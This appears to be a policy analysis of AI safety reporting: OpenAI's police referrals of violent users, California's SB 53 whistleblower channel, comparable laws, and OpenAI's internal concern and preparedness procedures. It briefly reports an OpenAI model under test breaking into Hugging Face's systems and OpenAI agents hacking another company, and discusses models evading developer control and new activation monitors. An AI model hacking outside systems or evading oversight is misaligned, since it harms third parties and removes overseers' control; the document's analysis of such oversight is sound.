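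OpenAI offered two cases as evidence that its referrals do good, and one of them shows how high F can be. Rijo describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the lawyer is right, it led to an innocent man being jailed on the basis of an incomplete transcript.

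Such a case also shows how little control OpenAI has once a report leaves the company. Its users live under very different police forces, and a government could use a flexible standard for dangerous speech to find dissidents as well as gunmen. Officials would probably ask OpenAI to widen a channel built for mass shootings.

Monitoring also affects people who are never reported. To find the few it reports, the company has to scan everyone's conversations and have staff read some of them. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes a worry about surveillance by companies as well as governments, and that worry applies before any referral. Someone who is ashamed of violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that would have urged them to see a doctor. Others may leave. In its December filing, OpenAI said that Van Rootselaar disliked its newer updates, wrote that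 she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. The formula omits these effects because it includes only the harm of each wrong referral.

After the shooting, an OpenAI spokesperson made a brief version of the argument to The Verge, saying the company tries to balance privacy with safety and to avoid the unintended harm of bringing in the police too broadly. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, though a company facing lawsuits has an obvious interest in that position. OpenAI's comparison with psychotherapists also supports it. A reviewer at OpenAI usually has only text, whereas a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, and even the therapist's duty, as OpenAI describes it, is limited to serious threats against identifiable people.

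The litigation may push OpenAI to report too many users to the police. Before Tumbler Ridge, the victims of an attack bore the consequences of a missed referral. Lawsuits now shift some of those consequences to the company. A harmless user who gets a visit from the police may never learn why and is much less likely to sue, so a legal department will tend to prefer reporting. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but its published process includes no way to contest a referral.

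I doubt these objections justify what happened in June 2025, though, because most of them are about large-scale reporting.

OpenAI staff had already read these chats and judged them bad enough for a ban, so the only further intrusion on privacy would have been a single report to the police. The objections to reporting are much stronger against a general rule that would refer thousands of similar accounts to the police.

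### Judging the decision without knowing the outcome

Anyone who reads the chats now knows what happened later, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they can have looked in June 2025. A sound policy will sometimes end in disaster. Suppose that reviewers decline to refer 1,000 users, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance of attacking someone, and that the right threshold for referral is 1 in 1,001. Every decision is correct, yet there is about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one of the users attacks someone. If one did, the press and the courts would see only that user's file, not the other 999.

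The plaintiffs allege that investigators recommended calling the RCMP in June 2025. If they did, then people with relevant training saw the danger without the benefit of hindsight. That would not prove them right, since they may have recommended referrals in many cases that came to nothing. Their record would settle much of the question if it showed how many referrals they had proposed that year, how many OpenAI had refused, and what became of the users.

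O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would refer the account today is also a judgement in hindsight, because she wrote it when everyone in the company knew whose account it was. A fairer test would give anonymised old cases to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, including some that ended in violence and many more that apparently did not. The Tumbler Ridge chats are too famous to include. If the reviewers picked out most of the dangerous users along with 2 percent of the others, OpenAI could estimate how many harmless people it would report to police under its new criteria. If they picked out 40 percent of the others, OpenAI would have good reason to tighten the criteria again.

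## California's SB 53: a reporting channel that must reach directors

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to show their directors certain warnings from staff. The requirement is part of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. Most of the act covers what developers must publish about their safety practices and what they must report to the state. A shorter part protects employees who report a danger and sets out what a large developer must do with those reports.

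### Who can report, and about what

The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The ban on retaliation applies to both, but only large developers must set up an internal reporting channel. According to LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds on 26 January 2026. Other companies have probably met both since then.

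The new rights belong to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. LawAI notes that a broad reading would cover anyone working on information security, while a narrow one might cover only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

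Covered employees can report that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules. They can also warn that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of these ways:

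- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Employees covered by SB 53 can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. A December 2025 article in the San Francisco Public Press described the law as protecting workers "only after the occurrence of harm", which confuses what employees can report with who is covered. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which employees the law covers.

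The definition still excludes many concerns that staff might raise. OpenAI's testers could not have used the catastrophic-risk provision to report that a GPT-4o update felt slightly off. The staff who discussed telling the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar could not have used it either, because they were worried about a violent user rather than a model that might kill 50 people in one of the listed ways.

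### What the company must do with a report

A large frontier developer has four main duties:

1. It must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. They need only believe in good faith that the information shows a qualifying danger or violation.
2. Every month, it must update the person who reported on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken.
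3. At least once each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. It must tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work or in writing every year.

The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. But this exception does not explicitly forbid the company from sharing the report with that person, nor does it bar that person from running the investigation. LawAI points out that the act never defines a "reasonable" process, and that employees may hesitate to use a channel run by the company's lawyers or by an executive they might want to report.

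To send monthly updates to an anonymous person, the company needs a two-way channel, such as one that gives each report a case number and a private inbox. Even then, if six people worked on a test, a report about its results probably came from one of them, and the act does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out which one.

Covered employees don't have to use the anonymous channel. They can go to a manager, to a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, to the Attorney General or to a federal authority, in any order. The developer cannot use a contract to stop them. But the act does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

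### One warning, from submission to the board papers

Suppose that an evaluator at a large frontier developer is testing a model due for release on 27 January 2027. On 6 January she concludes that it can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and that users could easily get around the planned safeguards. She reports this anonymously. A company that did no more than the act explicitly requires could handle her report like this:

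| Date | What happens | What the act requires by then |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | The evaluator submits her report | A reasonable process for receiving it |
| 27 January | The company releases the model | No ruling on the report and no pause |
| 6 February | She receives her first update | The status of the investigation and any action taken |
| 31 March | Officers and directors receive the report | The report and the company's response |

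The directors would learn of the danger nine weeks after the release. It could take longer, because "at least once each quarter" allows gaps of almost six months. If the company had already shared its first-quarter reports on 4 January, it could hold hers until 30 June. Even with a regular 91-day cycle, a concern that arrives at a random point has a 23 percent chance (21/91) of reaching directors within 21 days. Under the same rule, Thiokol's objection to the Challenger launch could have reached NASA's leaders two months after the accident.

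A sensible company would send an urgent report to its directors the same day, which the act allows. But the act does not name anyone who must decide whether the evaluator is right, set a deadline for a decision or require work to stop in the meantime. The monthly update to the evaluator need not give reasons, so "We investigated and took no action" would probably satisfy the act. The evaluator would at least know that the company had closed the case and could consider going to the Attorney General.

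The strongest pressure for a pause comes from another part of SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological capabilities until the model's safeguards pass certain tests. Releasing the model without passing them would then break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million, and any employee could report the violation to the Attorney General. In effect, the company would have set its own threshold and default in advance. But because the company writes the framework, it can also make the promise vague, which would give the evaluator much less to rely on.

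SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If the company called the model safe after the evaluator's report had gone into the board papers, it would find it harder to rely on that exception. Like Michael Griffin before STS-121, the directors could still go ahead, but they could not later claim they had not known about the risk.

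### If the company retaliates

If the company worked out who the evaluator was and dismissed her, she could sue. She would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That high standard could help with the penalty Burris measured, where managers seem sincerely to think less of employees who challenge them. But an employee who reported anonymously would presumably first have to show that the company knew who she was.

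She could also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continued. The judge must consider whether refusing one would deter other employees from using their rights, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she won, the court could make the company pay her legal fees.

An employee with only a suspicion has less protection. Good faith is enough to use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or violation. LawAI notes that an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and still have no claim under this part of the act. The hospital interviews by Martin and colleagues showed how easily a demand for evidence stops staff from raising early worries, and this gap could have the same effect.

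The fines are small for companies of this size. The act's penalties of up to $1 million cover failures to publish or report, false statements and breaches of a developer's own framework, but not retaliation or a missing internal channel. For those, LawAI points to an older Labor Code penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but how much is unclear. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes the act for not spelling out back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and expects further litigation over what employees can recover. LawAI is more optimistic and thinks a successful employee would be entitled to damages.

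### From an open letter to a statute

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks the employees feared were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements also prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. *A Right to Warn* called on companies to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Until such a process existed, the signatories wanted to remain free to go public.

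State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, after Newsom had vetoed his broader AI safety bill, SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) shows that the bill had a whistleblower chapter by 27 February. A draft from no later than April required an anonymous internal process that any employee could use. This closely resembles the letter's proposal, though that doesn't prove that Wiener took it from there.

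The channel therefore cannot have come from the California expert report of June 2025, which Newsom commissioned after the veto. The report did discuss the letter, name company boards as possible recipients of disclosures, and suggest that lawmakers consider protecting reports of risks even when no law is broken. Its clearest influence was on the transparency rules. Senator Scott Wiener's July announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described those rules as drawing on the experts' recommendations.

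Compared with the letter, the final act adds monthly updates and regular reports to directors. It leaves out the independent organisation and the freedom to go public, and does not expressly open its internal channel to former employees. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, late amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. When its reporter asked why, Wiener said he could not recall the details.

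### Criticisms and replies

Critics object most to the narrow definition of a covered employee. AI companies often use contractors to test their models, and an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice a problem. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would make misuse of the protections more likely. He said the sponsors took seriously companies' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into disputes. LawAI also sees an advantage in the limit, because safety staff are likely to make better-informed reports.

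These are reasonable arguments for limiting disclosures to outsiders, but they do little to justify limiting the internal channel. A contractor who warns the company's directors reveals no secrets to a competitor. Opening the channel to everyone would bring more mistaken reports, but the company could dismiss these after a quick review. Employees outside the safety team have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53, but not reports of dangers that break no law.

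Another criticism concerns the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said that employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough. She overstates the problem, since employees need only reasonable cause to believe that it is, a standard that LawAI considers generally favourable to whistleblowers. Still, the number may deter some people from reporting. LawAI observes that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, as well as a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, whereas New York's general law covers significant harm to even one person. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2026, and that Wiener considers this gap a mistake.

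Ganz and Koch argue more broadly in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the act leaves too much to individual employees. A developer must report an incident after it happens, but does not have to tell the state about a specific new danger in a released model before it causes harm, so an employee may have to risk their career to report it. Outside evaluators may understand the model just as well, but they get no protection because legislators removed it late in the process. Confidentiality agreements can also keep them quiet. Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which no respondent from a frontier AI company had much confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not give the number of respondents, and Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey. If the result is representative, many employees will see little point in going to the state, and the internal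 channel will matter more.

Other critics think the act goes too far. *More on SB 53* argues that California already had significant general protections and that the new ones have "serious side-effects". The existing protections were substantial, but they mainly covered reports of legal violations. To be protected without SB 53, the evaluator in the example would have had to identify a law that the release would break, even if she was certain the model was dangerous.

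### The first year

No enforcement action over the staff provisions appears to have become public by early December 2026. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, concerns the company's safeguards. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) still treated the act as in early implementation, with basic choices still to make about how to sort incident information. The Attorney General's office had announced by November 2025 that it was hiring an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch.

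The act provides no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. A poor internal reporting channel might therefore go unnoticed until an employee complained about it outside the company.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed, but it need not cover reports that stay inside a company. The public may therefore learn how many employees went to the state, but not how many warnings reached directors, how long they took to get there or how many arrived before a launch. Publishing those figures would cost developers little and reveal little about their technology. Legislators may soon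 be able to require it through AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December that would strengthen SB 53, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally included protections for employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Staff must instead rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers contractors and substantial dangers to public health or safety. Its protection is broader than SB 53's, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent of SB 53's internal channel or its reports to directors.

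The European Union's AI Act relies on an older law, the Whistleblowing Directive, to protect people who report violations, under a provision due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The directive covers more than employees and requires internal channels at companies with 50 or more workers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* cited that requirement as better practice for California. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up, and give feedback within three months. These rules are more specific than California's about who handles a report, but they do not require it to reach directors. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further, listing staff use of internal channels and appropriate company action on their reports as a sign of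 a healthy risk culture. The EU's AI Office also opened its own whistleblower channel in late 2025.

US Senator Charles Grassley proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security vulnerability or violation in good faith, with no minimum threshold for deaths or financial damage. It would also provide fuller remedies and prevent companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. It was still a bill in mid-2026, when the AI Whistleblower Initiative judged that it met most of the requirements for a strong law but proposed five categories of amendments.

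| Measure | Status | Must companies provide an internal channel? | Must reports reach directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | Yes, at least once each quarter |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No |
| EU, AI Act and Whistleblowing Directive | Due to apply together from 2 August 2026 | Yes, with 50 or more workers | No |
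| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in mid-2026 | Not among the provisions Luskin describes | Not among the provisions Luskin describes |

Congress could also override state AI laws, as the White House was urging it to do in March 2026, according to Cooley. If it replaced them only with protection from retaliation, employees outside California might gain new rights, but large developers would no longer be legally required to report staff warnings to directors.

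## OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns, compared with other developers'

SB 53 requires large developers to have a "reasonable" channel for staff warnings but leaves the design to them. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) on 12 January 2026, eleven days after the act took effect. The policy revises an older document and covers both workplace misconduct and AI safety concerns. Its anonymous channel, the Integrity Line, dates from April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026) and leads to OpenAI's own Compliance team. Two months after the line opened, *A Right to Warn* called for an anonymous process that would reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

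### What staff can raise

The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI, while SB 53 gives new rights only to employees with certain safety duties. OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, with no minimum number of deaths. The examples include misleading outputs, weak safeguards against known misuse, and gaps in testing or launch procedures. A tester's doubt about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would fit this definition. An investigator's objection to the decision not to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar would probably fit too, since the examples also mention weaknesses in monitoring.

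The policy also requires little evidence. An employee acts in good faith if they reasonably believe that the concern "needs to be further addressed". This standard suits a vague early doubt much better than SB 53's protection from retaliation, which requires reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act.

OpenAI forbids both obvious retaliation, such as demoting someone or reducing their responsibilities, and subtler forms, such as deliberately isolating them. The ban doesn't cover "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exception is hard to avoid, because without it nobody could criticise the work of a person who had once raised a concern. But it could also allow the lower ratings that Burris found challengers receive.

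Staff may report concerns to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. They have no general right to take them to the press. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. According to an appendix for European staff, EU law sometimes protects going public, for instance when there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

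### The route a concern takes

A safety concern moves through OpenAI's process roughly as follows:

1. The employee raises it in the ordinary course of work, such as a research discussion or a launch meeting.
2. An employee who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can take it to Compliance or use the Integrity Line.
3. Compliance tracks the concern and reviews it with experts in the subject.
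4. If they conclude that the appropriate people have made the decision or are making it, the review can end there.
5. Otherwise they may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.
6. Compliance tells the employee when the review has ended.

OpenAI prefers to handle safety concerns through ordinary discussion because judging them can be "a high context endeavor". This is sensible, since the colleagues who know a model best can often clear up a misunderstanding in minutes, but they may also be the people whose plan the concern would delay. OpenAI expects managers to escalate issues promptly but lets staff bypass them "at any time", so a manager cannot block a concern by doing nothing, as Stanley Reinartz did before the Challenger launch.

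The Integrity Line lets Compliance ask an anonymous employee for more information. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify the person, though the content of a report may still reveal who wrote it.

One passage in OpenAI's policy may discourage some of the staff whom the rest of the policy invites to speak. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to pause and consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, and a company needs some way to stop people from reopening every decision. However, an employee several levels below the decision often can't tell how good the reasoning was. The nurses who hesitated to call an emergency team doubted themselves too much, and this passage could lead a junior evaluator to do the same.

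### What the review tries to establish

The stated goal of Compliance's review is to determine whether "the right decision makers are making or have made" the safety decision, and whether they have enough information. Compliance does not rule on whether a model is dangerous, so an informed decision by the right person can pass the review even if it is wrong.

This test would have caught the failure before the Challenger launch. Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore were responsible for the launch decision and had not heard that Thiokol's engineers opposed it. A reviewer could have learned this by telephoning both men, without knowing whether a cold O-ring would seal. Before STS-121, Michael Griffin had heard both objections and had the authority to overrule them, so his decision would have passed the test.

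The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. One reviewer might have decided that the people who approved it were sufficiently informed, because they knew that some testers thought the model felt off. Another might have disagreed, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and nobody could say how serious the problem was. The policy does not define "sufficient information", so the result would depend heavily on who did the review.

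A lenient reviewer could also assume that a decision maker who was briefed on a concern understood it. Linda Ham's team heard a summary of the analysis of Columbia's foam strike, but did not see the charts or learn that the engineers still wanted pictures. To catch that failure, the reviewer would have to ask the person who raised the concern what evidence mattered, then ask the decision maker whether they had seen it.

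### Firmer promises for misconduct

OpenAI makes much more specific promises to people who report misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a security violation.

| | Misconduct report | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No stated time |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI checks for them before assigning the report | No stated check |
| Inquiry | For credible allegations, an investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved | Compliance and experts conduct a review that is expressly not a formal investigation |
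| Deadline | An update within 30 days of the report, absent extenuating circumstances | None |
| Reply | The outcome, as far as privacy and legal duties allow | Notice that the review has ended, and outcomes "to the extent appropriate" |
| Later contact | For some types of report, a possible check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closure | None described |

An employee who suspects a colleague of expense fraud therefore gets a clearer timetable than one who thinks a new model could help someone make a weapon. SB 53 fills part of this gap for the employees and dangers it covers by requiring monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, neither of which appears in the main text of OpenAI's policy.

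A useful deadline for a safety concern has to depend on the date of the event that the employee is worried about, so copying the misconduct deadlines would not solve the problem. Take the evaluator in the earlier example, who reports on 6 January 2027 that a model due for release on 27 January could help users make a biological weapon. If OpenAI treated her report as a misconduct report, it would aim to acknowledge it by 8 January and would have to update her by 5 February, nine days after the release.

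The line between the two procedures is also unclear. Intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies count as misconduct, but "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" appears among the examples of safety concerns. If a team skips a required test, the reporting procedure may depend on whether the team did so on purpose. The employee who notices rarely knows whether it was intentional, and finding out is one of the main reasons to investigate.

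In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main rulebook for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI makes a stronger promise to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance and to correct what it substantiates. This is hard to reconcile with a review that is not an investigation. The simplest way to do so would be for Compliance to treat every alleged breach of the framework as possible misconduct until it knows why the breach happened.

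A third procedure applies once something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may detect a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user complaints, and notice from regulators or the press. Staff then assess whether the event qualifies as an incident, decide how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate its cause, scope and impact, and contain it if necessary. OpenAI also checks whether it must tell the authorities.

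Under OpenAI's framework, an employee's report that a model has escaped its test environment should trigger an investigation, while an earlier warning that the environment looked weak would lead to a review. OpenAI commits to meeting legal deadlines for reports to authorities, but the framework sets no internal deadlines, does not name who decides on containment and does not mention replying to the employee. It refers to a separate incident response plan for the detailed procedures.

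### Should safety concerns get a lighter process?

OpenAI has good reasons not to investigate a safety concern as it would investigate fraud. Misconduct investigators ask whether somebody broke a rule, but in many safety disputes nobody did. Two competent evaluators can read the same test results and disagree about how much a model would help a novice build a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges that such concerns involve "good faith disagreements" and may not be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. A Compliance officer can't settle the scientific questions. And if Compliance could overrule the people responsible for a release, both would own the decision, and each might leave the hard choice to the other.

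A lighter process may also encourage staff to raise more warnings. The hospital staff interviewed by Martin and colleagues kept quiet about suspicions because reporting them started a formal process that could lead to blame. Many engineers would presumably rather ask for another look at a test than trigger an inquiry into the colleague who ran it.

These arguments justify the lack of a formal investigation, but not the lack of a timetable. Acknowledging a message takes a few minutes, however difficult the science. OpenAI's own test also makes a quick response easier, because a reviewer can usually find out within a day or two who is making a decision and what they have read. If answering the concern requires a new month-long experiment, Compliance can tell the employee that and tell the decision owner that the question remains open.

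The lack of a check for conflicts of interest probably matters more in safety disputes than in misconduct cases. Only a few people may understand a particular model or safeguard well enough to advise Compliance, and some of them will have built it or approved its release. OpenAI would sometimes lose needed expertise by excluding them, but it could record their role and ask for a second opinion.

The policy also does not require work to stop while Compliance reviews a concern, so a launch can go ahead before the review ends. Stopping work for every concern would be excessive, because the definition of a safety concern is broad enough to include a slightly misleading answer about tax. A better default would be to require whoever approves the launch to answer each concern in writing, which also suits testers' doubts. A weak concern would take perhaps an hour to answer, and the approver could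 not launch without knowing about a strong one.

An employee learns little from a notice that a review has ended unless it gives a reason. Leadership may have changed the plan, or read the evidence and disagreed, or Compliance may have seen no need to contact leadership. The policy describes no appeal against Compliance's conclusion. An employee who is still worried can go to a regulator, but would not know which of these had happened.

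### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

Compliance can send a concern to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose current published version dates from 15 April 2025, the SAG reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

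Leadership can also decide without the SAG. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot stop a release by withholding its recommendation. Leadership appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group, and appoints the members for one-year terms. Members who regularly recommended delays could therefore lose their seats, although the framework does not indicate that this has happened.

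Everybody knows who must decide under this arrangement, which is one clear advantage over the one Thiokol's engineers faced. A chief executive who accepts a risk cannot attribute the decision to a committee. NASA goes further by having its technical authorities report to headquarters separately from the programme. At OpenAI, by contrast, leadership controls both the release and the membership of the group that advises on it.

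The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is the main check on leadership. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The Foundation, a nonprofit, says the committee's remit covers safety and security across the whole company. Zico Kolter chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has worked on evaluating frontier models, joined in September 2026, which should help the committee question technical claims.

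The committee's powers matter only if it learns about a problem in time. Under the Raising Concerns Policy, Compliance escalates concerns to the committee "as appropriate", and no rule lists concerns that must be escalated. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that early signs suggest the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight, and wants it to account for how it handled a serious incident earlier in the year. The group relies on public information, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a board that announces no interventions has made any.

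A less noticed provision lets any OpenAI employee request a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The evaluator who was worried about biological weapons could use this to check whether her findings had reached the group. A similar summary might have helped Columbia's engineers, who knew that managers had turned down the pictures but mistook this for a ruling on their own request.

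The framework also sets thresholds, but only for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level, the default is to halt further development. This is a much stronger rule than anything in the Raising Concerns Policy, but it is meant for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a sycophantic chatbot would not trigger it.

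The Frontier Governance Framework uses SB 53's lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that it had. In those cases, staff who suspect a dangerous capability don't have to prove it before the company adds safeguards. OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", but does not commit to doing it every time.

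### What the rewrite has changed

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background that an OpenAI model under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that there was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported several changes to safety practices alongside the rewrite.

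The most concrete change was to automated monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that classifiers now examine the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text that the model processes). The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and they add about 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

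OpenAI thus has a 30-minute target for a warning from a classifier but no target for a warning from an employee. Both warnings only start a process in which somebody must still decide what to do, and OpenAI could set a target for reading employees' messages too. The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to do so. Automated monitoring works only where the company has chosen to run it, and an employee may notice that a model needs monitoring before anyone has switched it on.

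In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it seems not to have done so. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite, its *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the existing framework. A threshold agreed in advance gives much less protection if the company has to work out what the threshold requires after a model has crossed it, when a valuable product is waiting to be released. Thiokol and NASA had the same problem with the temperature limit for Challenger.

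OpenAI described parts of the new approach in later announcements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Each review is a natural point for employees to raise concerns and provides a date by which someone should have answered them.

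OpenAI appears not to have published a finished replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December. The division of roles from April 2025, in which the SAG recommends, leadership decides and the board committee oversees, is therefore still the latest it has published. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework still refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on releases.

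The staff behind these procedures may have changed more than the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report is right, Compliance may have lost an obvious group of experts to consult about a dangerous capability. If the members only moved to other teams, they could still advise, but perhaps with less independence from the people building the models.

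### How other developers compare

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the broadest comparison of AI companies' written commitments. They scored twelve developers' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

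Several of the findings bear on the elements of a signal-to-decision structure:

| Element | OpenAI's published documents | Frameworks of the twelve developers, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | The chief executive or a delegate decides on releases | It is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto |
| Senior officer responsible for risk | Not among the four companies credited with such a role or a similar one | Anthropic scored 75%; Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25%; the median was 0% |
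| Threshold | High and Critical levels of capability in three areas | Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it accepts |
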